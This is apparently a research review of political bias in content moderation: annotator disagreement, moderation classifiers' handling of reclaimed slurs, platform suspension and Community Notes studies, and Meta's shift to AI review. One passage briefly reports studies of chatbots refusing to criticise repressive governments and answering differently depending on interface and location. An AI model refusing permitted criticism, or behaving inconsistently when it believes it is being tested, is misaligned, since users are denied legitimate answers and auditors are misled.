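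Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44) than liberals did, but they rated the swearing as more offensive (0.17). Political leaning accounted for only about 14% of the variation between annotators in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted the ratings of these posts better (−0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism), which suggests that recruiting equal numbers from each party would only partly balance the labels.

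A second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Conservatives again gave posts in African American English higher ratings for racism, and this time for offensiveness too. On anti-Black posts, racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings, but political leaning no longer had a significant effect.

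Participants in both studies gave their personal opinions without a definition of "offensive" or "racist". Detailed rules would probably narrow the differences, but Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets labelled using detailed definitions are still biased against African American English.

Classifiers can inherit political differences among the people who label their training data. *Hope vs. Hate*, a 2025 study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, trained separate models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the human groups did, but they still differed along party lines.

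### Partisans mostly agree on targets and disagree on strictness

In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested whether Democrats and Republicans want to protect different groups. In December 2023 they showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked what they would do if they ran the platform. The researchers randomly varied the group under attack (Black, white, Jewish or Palestinian people), the party and social position of the post's author, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

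Participants chose to remove 60.4% of the posts about Black people, 58.6% about Jews, 54.8% about Palestinians and 54.6% about white people. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove posts attacking Black people or Jews than posts attacking white people. They clearly disagreed only about posts attacking Palestinians, which Democrats were more likely to remove than posts attacking white people, while Republicans were not. Neither group treated authors from the other party more harshly.

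The parties disagreed much more about how many posts to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, and the gap reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. Democrats were stricter even about posts attacking white people and posts by Democrats. They also overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people, while Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would.

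If this pattern held for a platform's labellers, replacing Republicans with Democrats would make a system look more lenient towards everyone, and the comparison between political sides might barely change. But if one side's violations were milder on average, the comparison would change, because stricter labellers would add more violations to that side's total.

But auditors can't assume that one party's supporters will always be the stricter raters. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) reanalysed 501,540 ratings that 16,221 Americans had given to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. On comments that divided the raters, liberals' odds of asking for removal were about 25% lower than conservatives'. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for how toxic each rater had found the comment, so conservatives asked for more removals because they perceived more toxicity. These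 results may differ from Solomon and colleagues' because the posts in that study were all attacks on ethnic groups, whereas general toxic comments include plenty of the swearing that conservatives rated as more offensive in the earlier study.

Solomon and colleagues also did not include attacks on parties, where party loyalty should matter most. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 20,976 mock posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans. The type and severity of the message mattered most to participants' judgements, but partisans also showed signs of favouring their own side.

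### When both sides accept that a post is false

Partisans may disagree about removing misinformation, even though being able to check claims seems to make the label easier to settle. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) distinguished three possible reasons in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. Partisans may disagree about what is true, they may want to keep falsehoods that help their party, or they may agree that a post is false but differ on whether platforms should remove false posts.

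In a summer 2021 survey, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans each saw two false headlines, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. They were told that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

| Response to false headlines | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would remove | 69% | 34% |
| Would report as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Consider removal censorship | 29% | 65% |
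| Would remove if it suits the other party | 75% | 34% |
| Would remove if it suits their own party | 64% | about 34% |
| Rate as accurate if it suits the other party | 11% | 21% |
| Rate as accurate if it suits their own party | 25% | 32% |

Republicans and Democrats differed most in their general willingness to remove false headlines. Republicans would remove few, whichever party the headlines suited, while Democrats would remove many but were 11 points more lenient towards those that suited their own side.

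Some people in both parties still believed the headlines, so Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the participants who rated them inaccurate. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to favour removal, and their leniency towards their own side was smaller but remained. The results were much the same for eight headlines that both parties had rated as similarly inaccurate. The favouritism is the less secure finding because it rests on only 18 headlines, and Republicans might have shown more favouritism with a different selection.

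A labelling form with only the question "Should this post be removed?" mixes all three kinds of disagreement. Separate questions about whether the claim is false and whether the written rule covers it would keep people's views on censorship out of their answers about accuracy. Those answers still wouldn't be neutral, because partisans disagreed about accuracy even after hearing the fact-checkers' verdict.

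### Reclaimed slurs: a test of judgement in context

Another difficulty is that the same words can be hateful from one speaker and friendly from another. Chance and Chang tested this with slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed as terms of pride or affection. Their audit covers community language, not party politics, but it shows how moderators handle decisions that depend on context missing from the post.

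Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a sexist one (the "b-word"). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Four general-purpose models and four moderation systems classified each slur as reclaimed or derogatory, with Perspective API as a baseline. Where a system returned only a score or a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, Chance and Chang converted it into one of the two labels.

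No system reliably matched the community's majority label. Across all posts, agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10, slightly below chance, to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, while the best system reached only 0.04 for the n-word. A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

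The definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Without definitions in the prompt, the models' explanations of the b-word used words such as "affectionately" and "playful". With them, explanations for all three slurs converged on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Wording from the definition of reclaimed use even appeared in explanations of derogatory verdicts. Decisions improved for some models and got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma improved the most, but largely by becoming more lenient. Adding a sentence that exempted reclaimed language lowered the average violation probability it assigned by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

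The reference labels are weak too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them from 21 annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of annotators. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, so the community members agreed about the n-word no more than chance would predict. A model can hardly match a majority label that a different handful of annotators might have reversed, so its low score mainly shows that the label is unstable.

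The comparison is also flawed because only the prompt with definitions told the models to assume, as the annotators did, that each post's author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction, since annotators often changed their minds about reporting a post when they imagined a different author. The general-purpose models are now more than two years old. The audit's best-supported finding is that some systems reacted to the slur and ignored how the author used it. WildGuard's blanket flagging supports this regardless of which annotators were right.

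### Which tasks are most exposed

Subtle political bias can most easily affect moderation where many posts are borderline, where people's labels follow their political opinions, and where the rule is vague. The table rates moderation tasks on these three criteria and ranks them by overall rating. Tied tasks are ordered by how political they are, then by the quality of the evidence. No one has measured all the tasks with one method, so the ratings are judgements and neighbouring tasks could easily swap ranks.

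| Rank | Task | Borderline cases | Link to political opinion | Vagueness of rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate against political groups | High | High | High | Survey experiment |
| 2 | Misinformation | High | High | Medium | Survey experiment |
| 3 | Election content | High | High | Medium | Counts of toxic posts |
| 4 | Praise of violence | Medium | High | High | Argument alone |
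| 5 | Irony and quotation | High | Medium | Medium | Tests of models |
| 6 | Reclaimed slurs | High | Low | High | Audit of models |
| 7 | Incitement | Medium | Medium | Low | Survey experiments |
| 8 | Spam | Low | Low | Low | Argument alone |

Detecting hate against political groups comes first among the tasks most exposed to bias because fierce criticism of a party is legitimate, and no clear line separates it from abuse of the party's supporters. The favouritism that Munzert and colleagues found shows that labels can depend on political loyalty. Developers may also have too few examples to work with. *HateDay* (2024), a study of a representative day on Twitter, found that for two thirds of the 12 languages and countries it covered, political hate made up a much larger share of hate speech on the platform than of academic datasets.

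Misinformation moderation ranks second in exposure to bias, based on evidence from Appel and colleagues. Its rules can be more precise, such as a ban on false polling dates, and official records can settle some cases.

Election content combines the first two tasks and adds time pressure. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic material in 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral posts. This suggests that partisan posts come close to breaking moderation rules more often, though it doesn't show that moderators treat them unequally. Right-leaning posts were more often toxic on most issues, but toxicity was more intense in left-leaning posts about the economy, healthcare and guns. An audit that sampled only immigration posts could therefore find a very different base rate of toxicity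 from one that sampled healthcare posts.

The case that moderating praise of violence is exposed to political bias rests on argument alone. "They died as heroes" may be a tribute or a glorification of terrorism, depending on how the reader sees the cause. Rules that rely on a government's list of terrorist organisations reduce this vagueness, but they also adopt the government's choices about which groups to list.

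Irony and quotation produce many errors that have nothing to do with a model's politics. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that every model they tested had critical failures on irony. In *HateDay*, many of the posts that scored highest for hate only mentioned someone else's hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". According to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), systems with this weakness suppress people arguing against hate, and teaching the systems to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it helps. Such errors become partisan if one side jokes or quotes its opponents more than the other does, which is plausible but untested in these studies.

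Reclaimed slurs also have many borderline cases that the rules often leave unclear, but people disagree about them more within communities than between political parties. The Annenberg School for Communication reports a related failure, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences praising the targeted group.

People agree more about incitement. Political Science Now's *Americans show little support for content moderation of toxic speech* describes an experiment in which violent threats raised support for moderation by about 42 percentage points, while uncivil or intolerant posts raised it only a little. Solomon and colleagues found majorities in both parties for suspending accounts that posted violent speech about ethnic groups, though support ranged from 64% to 85% depending on party. Support also varied by target, with threats against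 LGBTQ people drawing more support for moderation than threats against billionaires. Veiled calls such as "run them out of this town" would probably divide people more than the open threats in these experiments.

Spam is a less contested label. A rule against posting the same link 500 times in an hour requires little interpretation, so a labeller's politics shouldn't affect how it is applied. But campaigns send bulk messages, and a filter could still treat two parties' fundraising links differently, as ChatGPT's warnings did with WinRed and ActBlue.

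### Three ways to handle disagreement

Most datasets reduce several labels to one by majority vote. This takes little effort and gives the auditor a clear answer, but it treats a 6–4 split the same as a unanimous vote. The result can also depend on which annotators the researcher keeps. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) cites a finding that, in a set of harmful prompts rated for AI training, removing annotators who gave inconsistent answers flipped the majority label on 18.6% of the prompts.

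A politically balanced panel gives each side equal weight, so one party's supporters can't outvote the other's just because there are more of them in the annotator pool. The third method keeps the full distribution of labels, such as 60% of annotators saying they would remove a post, and scores the system against that share.

The choice can reverse an audit's result. Suppose ten annotators, seven supporters of Party A and three of Party B, label 100 attacks on each party. For each party, 80 of the attacks are clearly permitted, and the system leaves them up. The other 20 are borderline, and the system flags 10 of them. Six of the seven A supporters and none of the B supporters would remove each borderline attack on A. One A supporter and all three B supporters would remove each borderline attack on B.

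| Method | Support for removing attacks on A / on B | Wrongful flags, attacks on A / on B | Missed violations, attacks on A / on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60% / 40% | 0 / 10 | 10 / 0 |
| Equal weight per party, then majority | 43% / 57% | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 |
| Full distribution | 60% / 40% | 4 / 6 | 6 / 4 |
| Full distribution, equal weight per party | 43% / 57% | 5.7 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 5.7 |

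If the labels are set by majority vote, the system appears to favour B, because it removes acceptable criticism of B and leaves up violating attacks on A. It appears to favour A if the parties are weighted equally instead. Both results come from the same annotator votes and the same moderation decisions, with 10 posts flagged in each hundred.

Keeping the distribution of annotators' labels makes the apparent bias much smaller. Each of the 10 flagged attacks on A counts as 0.4 of a mistake, because 40% of the annotators would have left it up, which gives 4 wrongful flags. But the distribution still depends on who was in the annotator pool, and giving the parties equal weight changes the direction of the bias again. An audit should use both corrections and treat a finding that changes sign between methods as a disagreement among the annotators.

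Balanced panels are less reliable when one side has few members, because each of those members has more influence on the result. In the example, a B supporter's vote counts 7/3 times as much as an A supporter's. If one of the three B supporters had voted to remove the attacks on A, support for removal would have risen from 43% to 60%, reversing the verdict. Recruiting enough people from both sides is much better than reweighting a lopsided pool.

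Chen and Lee simulated how voting rules interact with the make-up of a panel. They varied the share of women, racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group the panel would remove. As women went from 10% to 90% of the pool, the gap between women's and men's protection shifted by 11 percentage points when a majority of the five panel members had to vote for removal. It shifted by 33 points when any one member could remove a comment, and by 5 when four had to agree. The four-vote rule also removes less, which shrinks every gap. The simulation didn't vary party membership, but it suggests that platforms that act on a single complaint have the most reason to check who is complaining.

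Matching the pool to the population didn't protect everyone equally. When five people drawn from the pool decided by majority vote, lesbian, gay and bisexual people remained less protected than others until they made up about 70% of the pool. Supporters of a small party could face the same problem if a panel mirrored the electorate.

Letting annotators discuss content may reduce their disagreement, which voting only measures. *Working in groups can help Republicans and Democrats agree* describes an experiment with over 600 people in which groups reached near-perfect agreement on controversial content, while people working alone reached 38% agreement. However, groups can agree on a wrong answer, and annotators who have talked no longer provide independent labels. An auditor who wants both independent labels and a group consensus can record individual judgements before the discussion starts.

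Full distributions of annotators' labels let an auditor examine who disagrees. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which annotator characteristics help explain polarised toxicity labels, and found that ethnicity and gender were consistent factors. A majority label would have erased that information. But the share for any single post is imprecise. With ten annotators and an evenly divided public, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a 6–4 split could easily have been 4–6. The distribution becomes informative over many posts, but the platform still has to decide about each one and choose how much support for removal is enough.

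## What the records of working platforms show

Studies with labelled test sets show how people and models judge posts that researchers have chosen. Platforms' records cover decisions that affected real users, but outsiders can see only some of those decisions. A suspended account is easy to notice because its page stops working. A missing post is harder to interpret because its author may have deleted it. Fact-checks and similar labels are public. Demotion (showing a post to fewer people) is very hard to detect from outside. Usually only the user and the company know about an appeal.

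Companies also publish totals. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps in about three months. Such totals don't show which political side lost posts, and neither does the EU's public database of moderation decisions. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a collection of scholars' statements (Jackson, 2025), Anna Lenhart noted that the database gives the reason for each decision and how automated it was, but leaves out the post and the account.

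Researchers tend to infer users' politics from their hashtags or the accounts they follow, then count the sanctions on each side. A gap doesn't by itself show bias, because even-handed enforcement also produces one when one side breaks the rules more often. The side the platform favours can even receive more sanctions. Suppose each side has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 on side A and 200 on side B repeatedly break the rules. If the platform suspends half of A's offenders and 90% of B's, it is far more lenient towards A, yet it suspends 500 of A's users and only 180 of B's. This is plausible. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, an openly opinionated article, asserts that Twitter and Facebook loosened their rules for Trump supporters to avoid looking biased.

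### Suspensions after the 2020 US election

Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues examined one such gap in a paper that *Nature* published in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each account shared in the month before the election, and nine months later they checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

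Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (roughly 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (roughly 200). The Trump group's suspension rate was 4.4 times the Biden group's.

To compare the two groups' behavior, the researchers looked at links to 60 news sites, the 20 highest-volume sites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the researchers also collected ratings from 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By the laypeople's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* Trump-hashtag users still shared more such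 links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

The lay raters don't seem to have marked sites down simply for being conservative. They gave relatively high scores to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as to the *New York Times*, and their lowest scores went to obscure sites such as Before It's News. The researchers found a similar link between conservatism and sharing low-quality information in seven other datasets. These came from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments between 2016 and 2023 and included people in 16 countries.

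They then simulated a rule that ignored politics altogether. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, each link to a low-quality site carried a 1% chance of suspension. A user who shared n such links would therefore face this risk:

chance of suspension = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Sharing ten links gives a user a 9.6% risk of suspension, and sharing forty gives a 33.1% risk. The rule would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users, based on the links that the 9,000 users had actually shared and the balanced lay raters' judgments of quality. The fact-checkers' ratings gave equivalent results.

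The simulated ratio is well below the real one of 4.4, but the difference doesn't measure Twitter's bias. The 1% was an assumption, and another value would have changed the ratio. The simulation also covered only one kind of misconduct. Trump-hashtag users were estimated to be more likely to be bots, so a neutral rule against automated accounts would have further widened the gap between the two groups. David Broniatowski, another scholar in Jackson's collection, also recalls that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Those removals fell within the study's nine months.

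### Shared raters and unmeasured conduct

Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University explain why this kind of research may not persuade conservatives. If the people who decide what counts as misinformation are biased, a platform that follows their judgements will be biased too, and researchers who rely on the same judgements will not detect the bias. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 2023 Harvard survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

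The Republican-only ratings are the best reply to this objection, since left-leaning experts had no part in them. The reply is incomplete because the raters judged whole websites. An unreliable site can publish an accurate story, and laypeople may distrust a site because they have never heard of it. Links to news sites also make up only a small part of what people post.

Another objection is that nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended these accounts. As Reason points out, low-quality sharing is only one plausible explanation. Some users may have lost their accounts over threats, spam or fake identities, which the researchers could not fully observe. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart from the paper with a caption stating that political orientation "is not a unique predictor of getting suspended". In this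 sample, political orientation was correlated with other predictors of suspension, and observation alone can't fully separate them.

Mosleh and colleagues can accept this objection and keep their main argument, which is that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove bias. That argument only requires that a neutral rule would also have produced a large gap. They say their analysis does not rule out bias, so Techdirt goes further than the data when it presents the study as confirmation that moderation targets nonsense rather than ideology. The results also do not describe conservatives in general, since the sample consisted of politically active Twitter users during one election.

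The researchers also defend the uneven outcome. They distinguish disparate treatment, which means applying different rules to different people, from disparate impact, which means that one rule affects some groups more than others. They consider disparate impact acceptable here because platforms have legitimate reasons to reduce misinformation and bots. Facebook's rules on vaccine misinformation also had a disparate impact. Broniatowski and colleagues found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones, and the sceptical content was more likely to be right-leaning. But Facebook also appears to have removed some pro-vaccine content, which suggests that the rules were clumsily enforced as well as uneven in their effects.

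Researchers can reduce the problem of unmeasured conduct by comparing posts that are alike in everything they can measure. In *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang et al. compared comments under left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos, testing for equal flag rates ("independence") and equal error rates ("separation"). They used propensity scoring to balance the two groups on measured features, including hate speech and extremeness, and found that comments in both groups were then equally likely to disappear. This comes closer to a test of neutrality than a raw count does, but the result depends on how well the researchers measured hate speech, and a video's politics may not match the commenter's.

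### Community Notes and the two routes to a gap

Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), uses no professional fact-checkers. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. The platform shows a note only if a "bridging algorithm" finds agreement among raters with diverse perspectives. The post stays up with a label under it.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They used two methods to infer each poster's politics from the accounts they followed. When the two methods disagreed or one gave no answer, they used a language model to classify the poster from recent posts. They kept only posters whom at least two methods placed on the same side.

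| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The ratio of 2.31 is the product of the two ratios above it, so about half of the imbalance arose when users chose which posts to annotate and the rest when raters judged the notes. The imbalance from the rating stage remained after Renault and colleagues controlled for topic, follower numbers, verified status and how much each author posted. Republicans' posts received 81.9% of the helpful notes on health, the highest share for any topic, and 63.7% of those on the economy, the lowest.

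All the estimates show a gap in the same direction, but its size depends on how the researchers classified authors. One of the two follower-based methods, used alone, gave a ratio of 1.7, and the other gave 2.1. A few months before publication, Rand told Jackson that the excess was 67%, which matches the lower estimate.

Renault and colleagues considered whether X simply had more Republicans. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more posts than Republicans, although the Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the company. The researchers also considered whether most note writers were Democrats. They argue that the bridging algorithm should then have made the partisan imbalance smaller among helpful notes than among proposed notes, but it was larger.

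The second argument is good evidence that the notes on Republicans' posts weren't mostly unfounded complaints, but it is weaker evidence that contributors searched both sides' posts equally hard. The bridging algorithm only filters notes that contributors have already written, so it protects precision but does little for recall. If sides A and B each publish 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors find 600 of A's and 400 of B's because more people are checking A's posts, A will have 1.5 times as many notes even if every note is correct.

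Even if contributors' choices explained all of the first ratio, the second would still mean that notes on Republicans' posts were about one and a half times as likely to succeed. That figure also depends partly on who proposes notes. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 reached helpful status, which suggests that some people write notes with little chance of success on the posts of opponents they dislike. If one side's opponents do this more often, notes on that side's posts will have a lower success rate, whatever the quality of the posts.

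Tucker and Sanderson think Community Notes may persuade people who distrust fact-checkers, because the judgement comes from users who normally disagree. Community Notes answers their objection about shared raters better than the 2020 study does. However, Mosleh and Rand worked on both papers, so confirmation from an independent team would be valuable.

### Reddit's volunteer moderators

On Reddit, volunteers run each community and can delete comments without anyone else's agreement. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. The researchers examined more than 600 million comments (Dataconomy, 2024) from over a hundred communities (University of Michigan, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

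On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. The averages are close, but the bias the researchers describe depends on the political distance between an individual moderator and an individual comment. A left-wing moderator may delete conservative comments in one community while a right-wing moderator deletes progressive ones in another. An audit that reported a single figure for the whole site could then find the removals balanced, even though each community had silenced its own minority.

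Unmeasured differences in conduct may also explain why a forum removes dissenters' posts more often. Someone who argues against the prevailing view may be ruder than the regulars or attract more complaints from them. A higher removal rate for dissenters is convincing evidence of bias only if the comparison holds tone and the community's rules constant.

A note on X needs support from people with different outlooks to be rated helpful, while a single Reddit moderator can remove a post. It is therefore reasonable to trust a partisan gap in helpful notes more than one in Reddit removals as a guide to what users posted. The comparison is loose, because Community Notes deals with misleading claims and Reddit moderators enforce many kinds of rules.

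### What an AI would learn from these decisions

A model trained on Community Notes would learn that Republicans' posts receive more notes rated helpful. This may partly reflect a real difference in how often each party's posts are misleading, in which case a good detector would flag more posts by Republicans. But the model could also use partisan vocabulary as a shortcut. Among posts with a proposed note, a program given only the author's party would score a Republican's post at about 0.10 and a Democrat's at about 0.07. A model that picks up the same signal from words such as "MAGA" would score a true post by a Republican higher than an equally true post by a Democrat, even if the author's name were hidden.

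Posts without a helpful note are also poor examples of accurate posts. Many lack one because too few people rated the notes, or because nobody wrote any. If contributors check one side less, a model trained on these data would learn to miss that side's falsehoods.

A model trained on one Reddit community's removals would treat dissent from that community as a violation. Training on many communities might average out their biases, but only if similar numbers of removals came from left-leaning and right-leaning moderators. If most came from left-leaning moderators, the model would learn their view of conservatives and apply it everywhere, including in forums whose moderators would have decided otherwise.

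R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 Community Notes from September 2025 to March 2026, 7.4% of the total. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, compared with 8.9% of notes by humans. A slanted AI writer can't publish notes by itself, because people still decide which ones appear. But it can affect which posts get checked, and a high share of helpful notes doesn't show that it checks both sides equally.

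*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, reports that the training data for Meta's new moderation models included human reviewers' past rulings on appeals. If users on one political side appeal more often, their cases will be more common in that data.

### Meta's move to AI review

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI moderation on its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Its early results mostly concerned fraud and sexual content, where a moderator's politics should matter least. The new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

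By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems were making errors with wide political consequences, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They said that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two thirds, that the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users had few ways to undo a mistake. Some staff also suggested that opaque AI can obscure who is responsible for a contentious decision.

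Meta called claims that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation "baseless" and said that the same rules apply to everyone, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It added that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Those figures could be entirely correct and still leave one side worse off. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on each side's posts, and the AI makes 13% fewer in total:

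| Mistakes | Side A | Side B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI, improvement shared equally | 87 | 87 | 174 |
| AI, improvement on one side only | 60 | 114 | 174 |

In the last row, side B suffers more mistakes than before and nearly twice as many as side A. The additional violations could also come mostly from one side. The averages combine different kinds of content, so large gains on scams could raise them even if results on political speech got worse.

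Meta says that before deploying its AI, it checks for mistakes by comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers have a political lean, a model that copies it will score well. Meta also says that it checks for fairness, but its published examples give results by type of violation, not by political side.

### Election complaints and takedown counts

A dispute in Brazil in October 2026 shows how little an outsider can conclude from a restriction. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring his rival, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that one piece of evidence was an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio, future president". The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta blamed technical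 errors and denied treating the candidates unequally.

The electoral court ordered equal treatment, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfairness too. Prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical fault can also affect one account more than another because of the account's size, its posting pattern or the number of complaints against it. If the internal messages are as *Folha* described them, they are stronger evidence of unequal treatment than most outside observers get, because they allow a comparison between two candidates in the same race, though they don't establish that politics caused the difference.

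In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during its national day of action on 17 October. The company first blamed unusually high rates of activity, then said the next day that its security systems had detected a tool based on the chatbot Claude reading profiles and posts. A suspension at the height of a protest does political damage whatever its cause, but a test of how Meta's models judge the wording of posts would not have revealed this problem, because on either explanation the suspension came from a system that detects suspicious behaviour.

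*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous monthly rate. The increase coincided with the AI rollout and deserves investigation, but these counts can't show how much of it the AI caused. Repro Uncensored collects cases through a public reporting form and describes its published list as a selection. The count can rise because more people hear of the form, even if the number of takedowns doesn't.

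The count also doesn't show how many accounts on each side Meta left alone, or how many of the removed accounts had broken a rule, and a test of neutrality would need both figures. Opponents can also cause takedowns by filing complaints. Repro Uncensored has documented around 100 cases since late August 2026 in which coordinated copyright complaints targeted Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations. Even if a platform processed every complaint the same way, it would still penalise whichever side had the more determined opponents.

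### Chatbots that answer differently by place and interface

Some recent research on deployed AI examines what chatbots say, not how platforms moderate users' posts. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published a study of chatbots' refusals to criticise repressive governments. Papers at two 2026 research meetings, FOCI and NDSS, provide evidence that the same model can behave differently depending on the interface and the location. The differences between interfaces still raise a practical concern for moderation, because a researcher who tests a model through its public chat window may not be testing the system that a platform runs.

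## Public trust and how to measure it

A moderation system's decisions determine whether it treats political sides alike. Surveys and experiments can measure whether people think it does. To connect the two, researchers can ask whether people trust a system more when there is good evidence that it is fair, and less when there is good evidence that it isn't.

A platform may apply its rules evenly and still lose users' trust, because people hear mostly about removals that anger their own side. A platform may also favour one party for years without anyone noticing, since users rarely see what happened to the other side's posts.

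An audit report should bring people's trust in a moderation system closer to what its fairness warrants, so a report that raises trust in a biased system has failed. Suppose one system is fair and another wrongly flags Party A's supporters twice as often as Party B's. People who know nothing about either system rate their trust in both at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. A reassuring report with few numbers raises both ratings to 4.8. A report that discloses more raises trust in the fair system to 4.6 and lowers trust in the biased one to 3.0. A company that judged the reports by average trust would prefer the first, because it produces an average of 4.8 and the second produces 3.8. But Party A's supporters would then have less reason to appeal or complain, and the bias would probably last longer.

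### What Americans believe about political censorship

Pew Research Center (2024) asks Americans how likely they think it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find ...". The table shows the share who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters.

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
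|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72% | 85% | 62% |
| 2020 | 73% | 90% | 59% |
| 2022 | 77% | similar to 2024 | 66% |
| February 2024 | 83% | 93% | 74% |

The last two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, whose 2024 figures are based on a survey of 10,133 adults. Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018) and Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) reported the earlier figures.

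The belief was already close to universal among Republicans in 2020, so most of the later growth came from Democrats. Republicans were still more certain in 2024, when 66% of them thought such censorship very likely, compared with 25% of Democrats. Elon Musk bought Twitter between the last two surveys, which may have made more Democrats suspicious, but the question didn't cover respondents' reasons.

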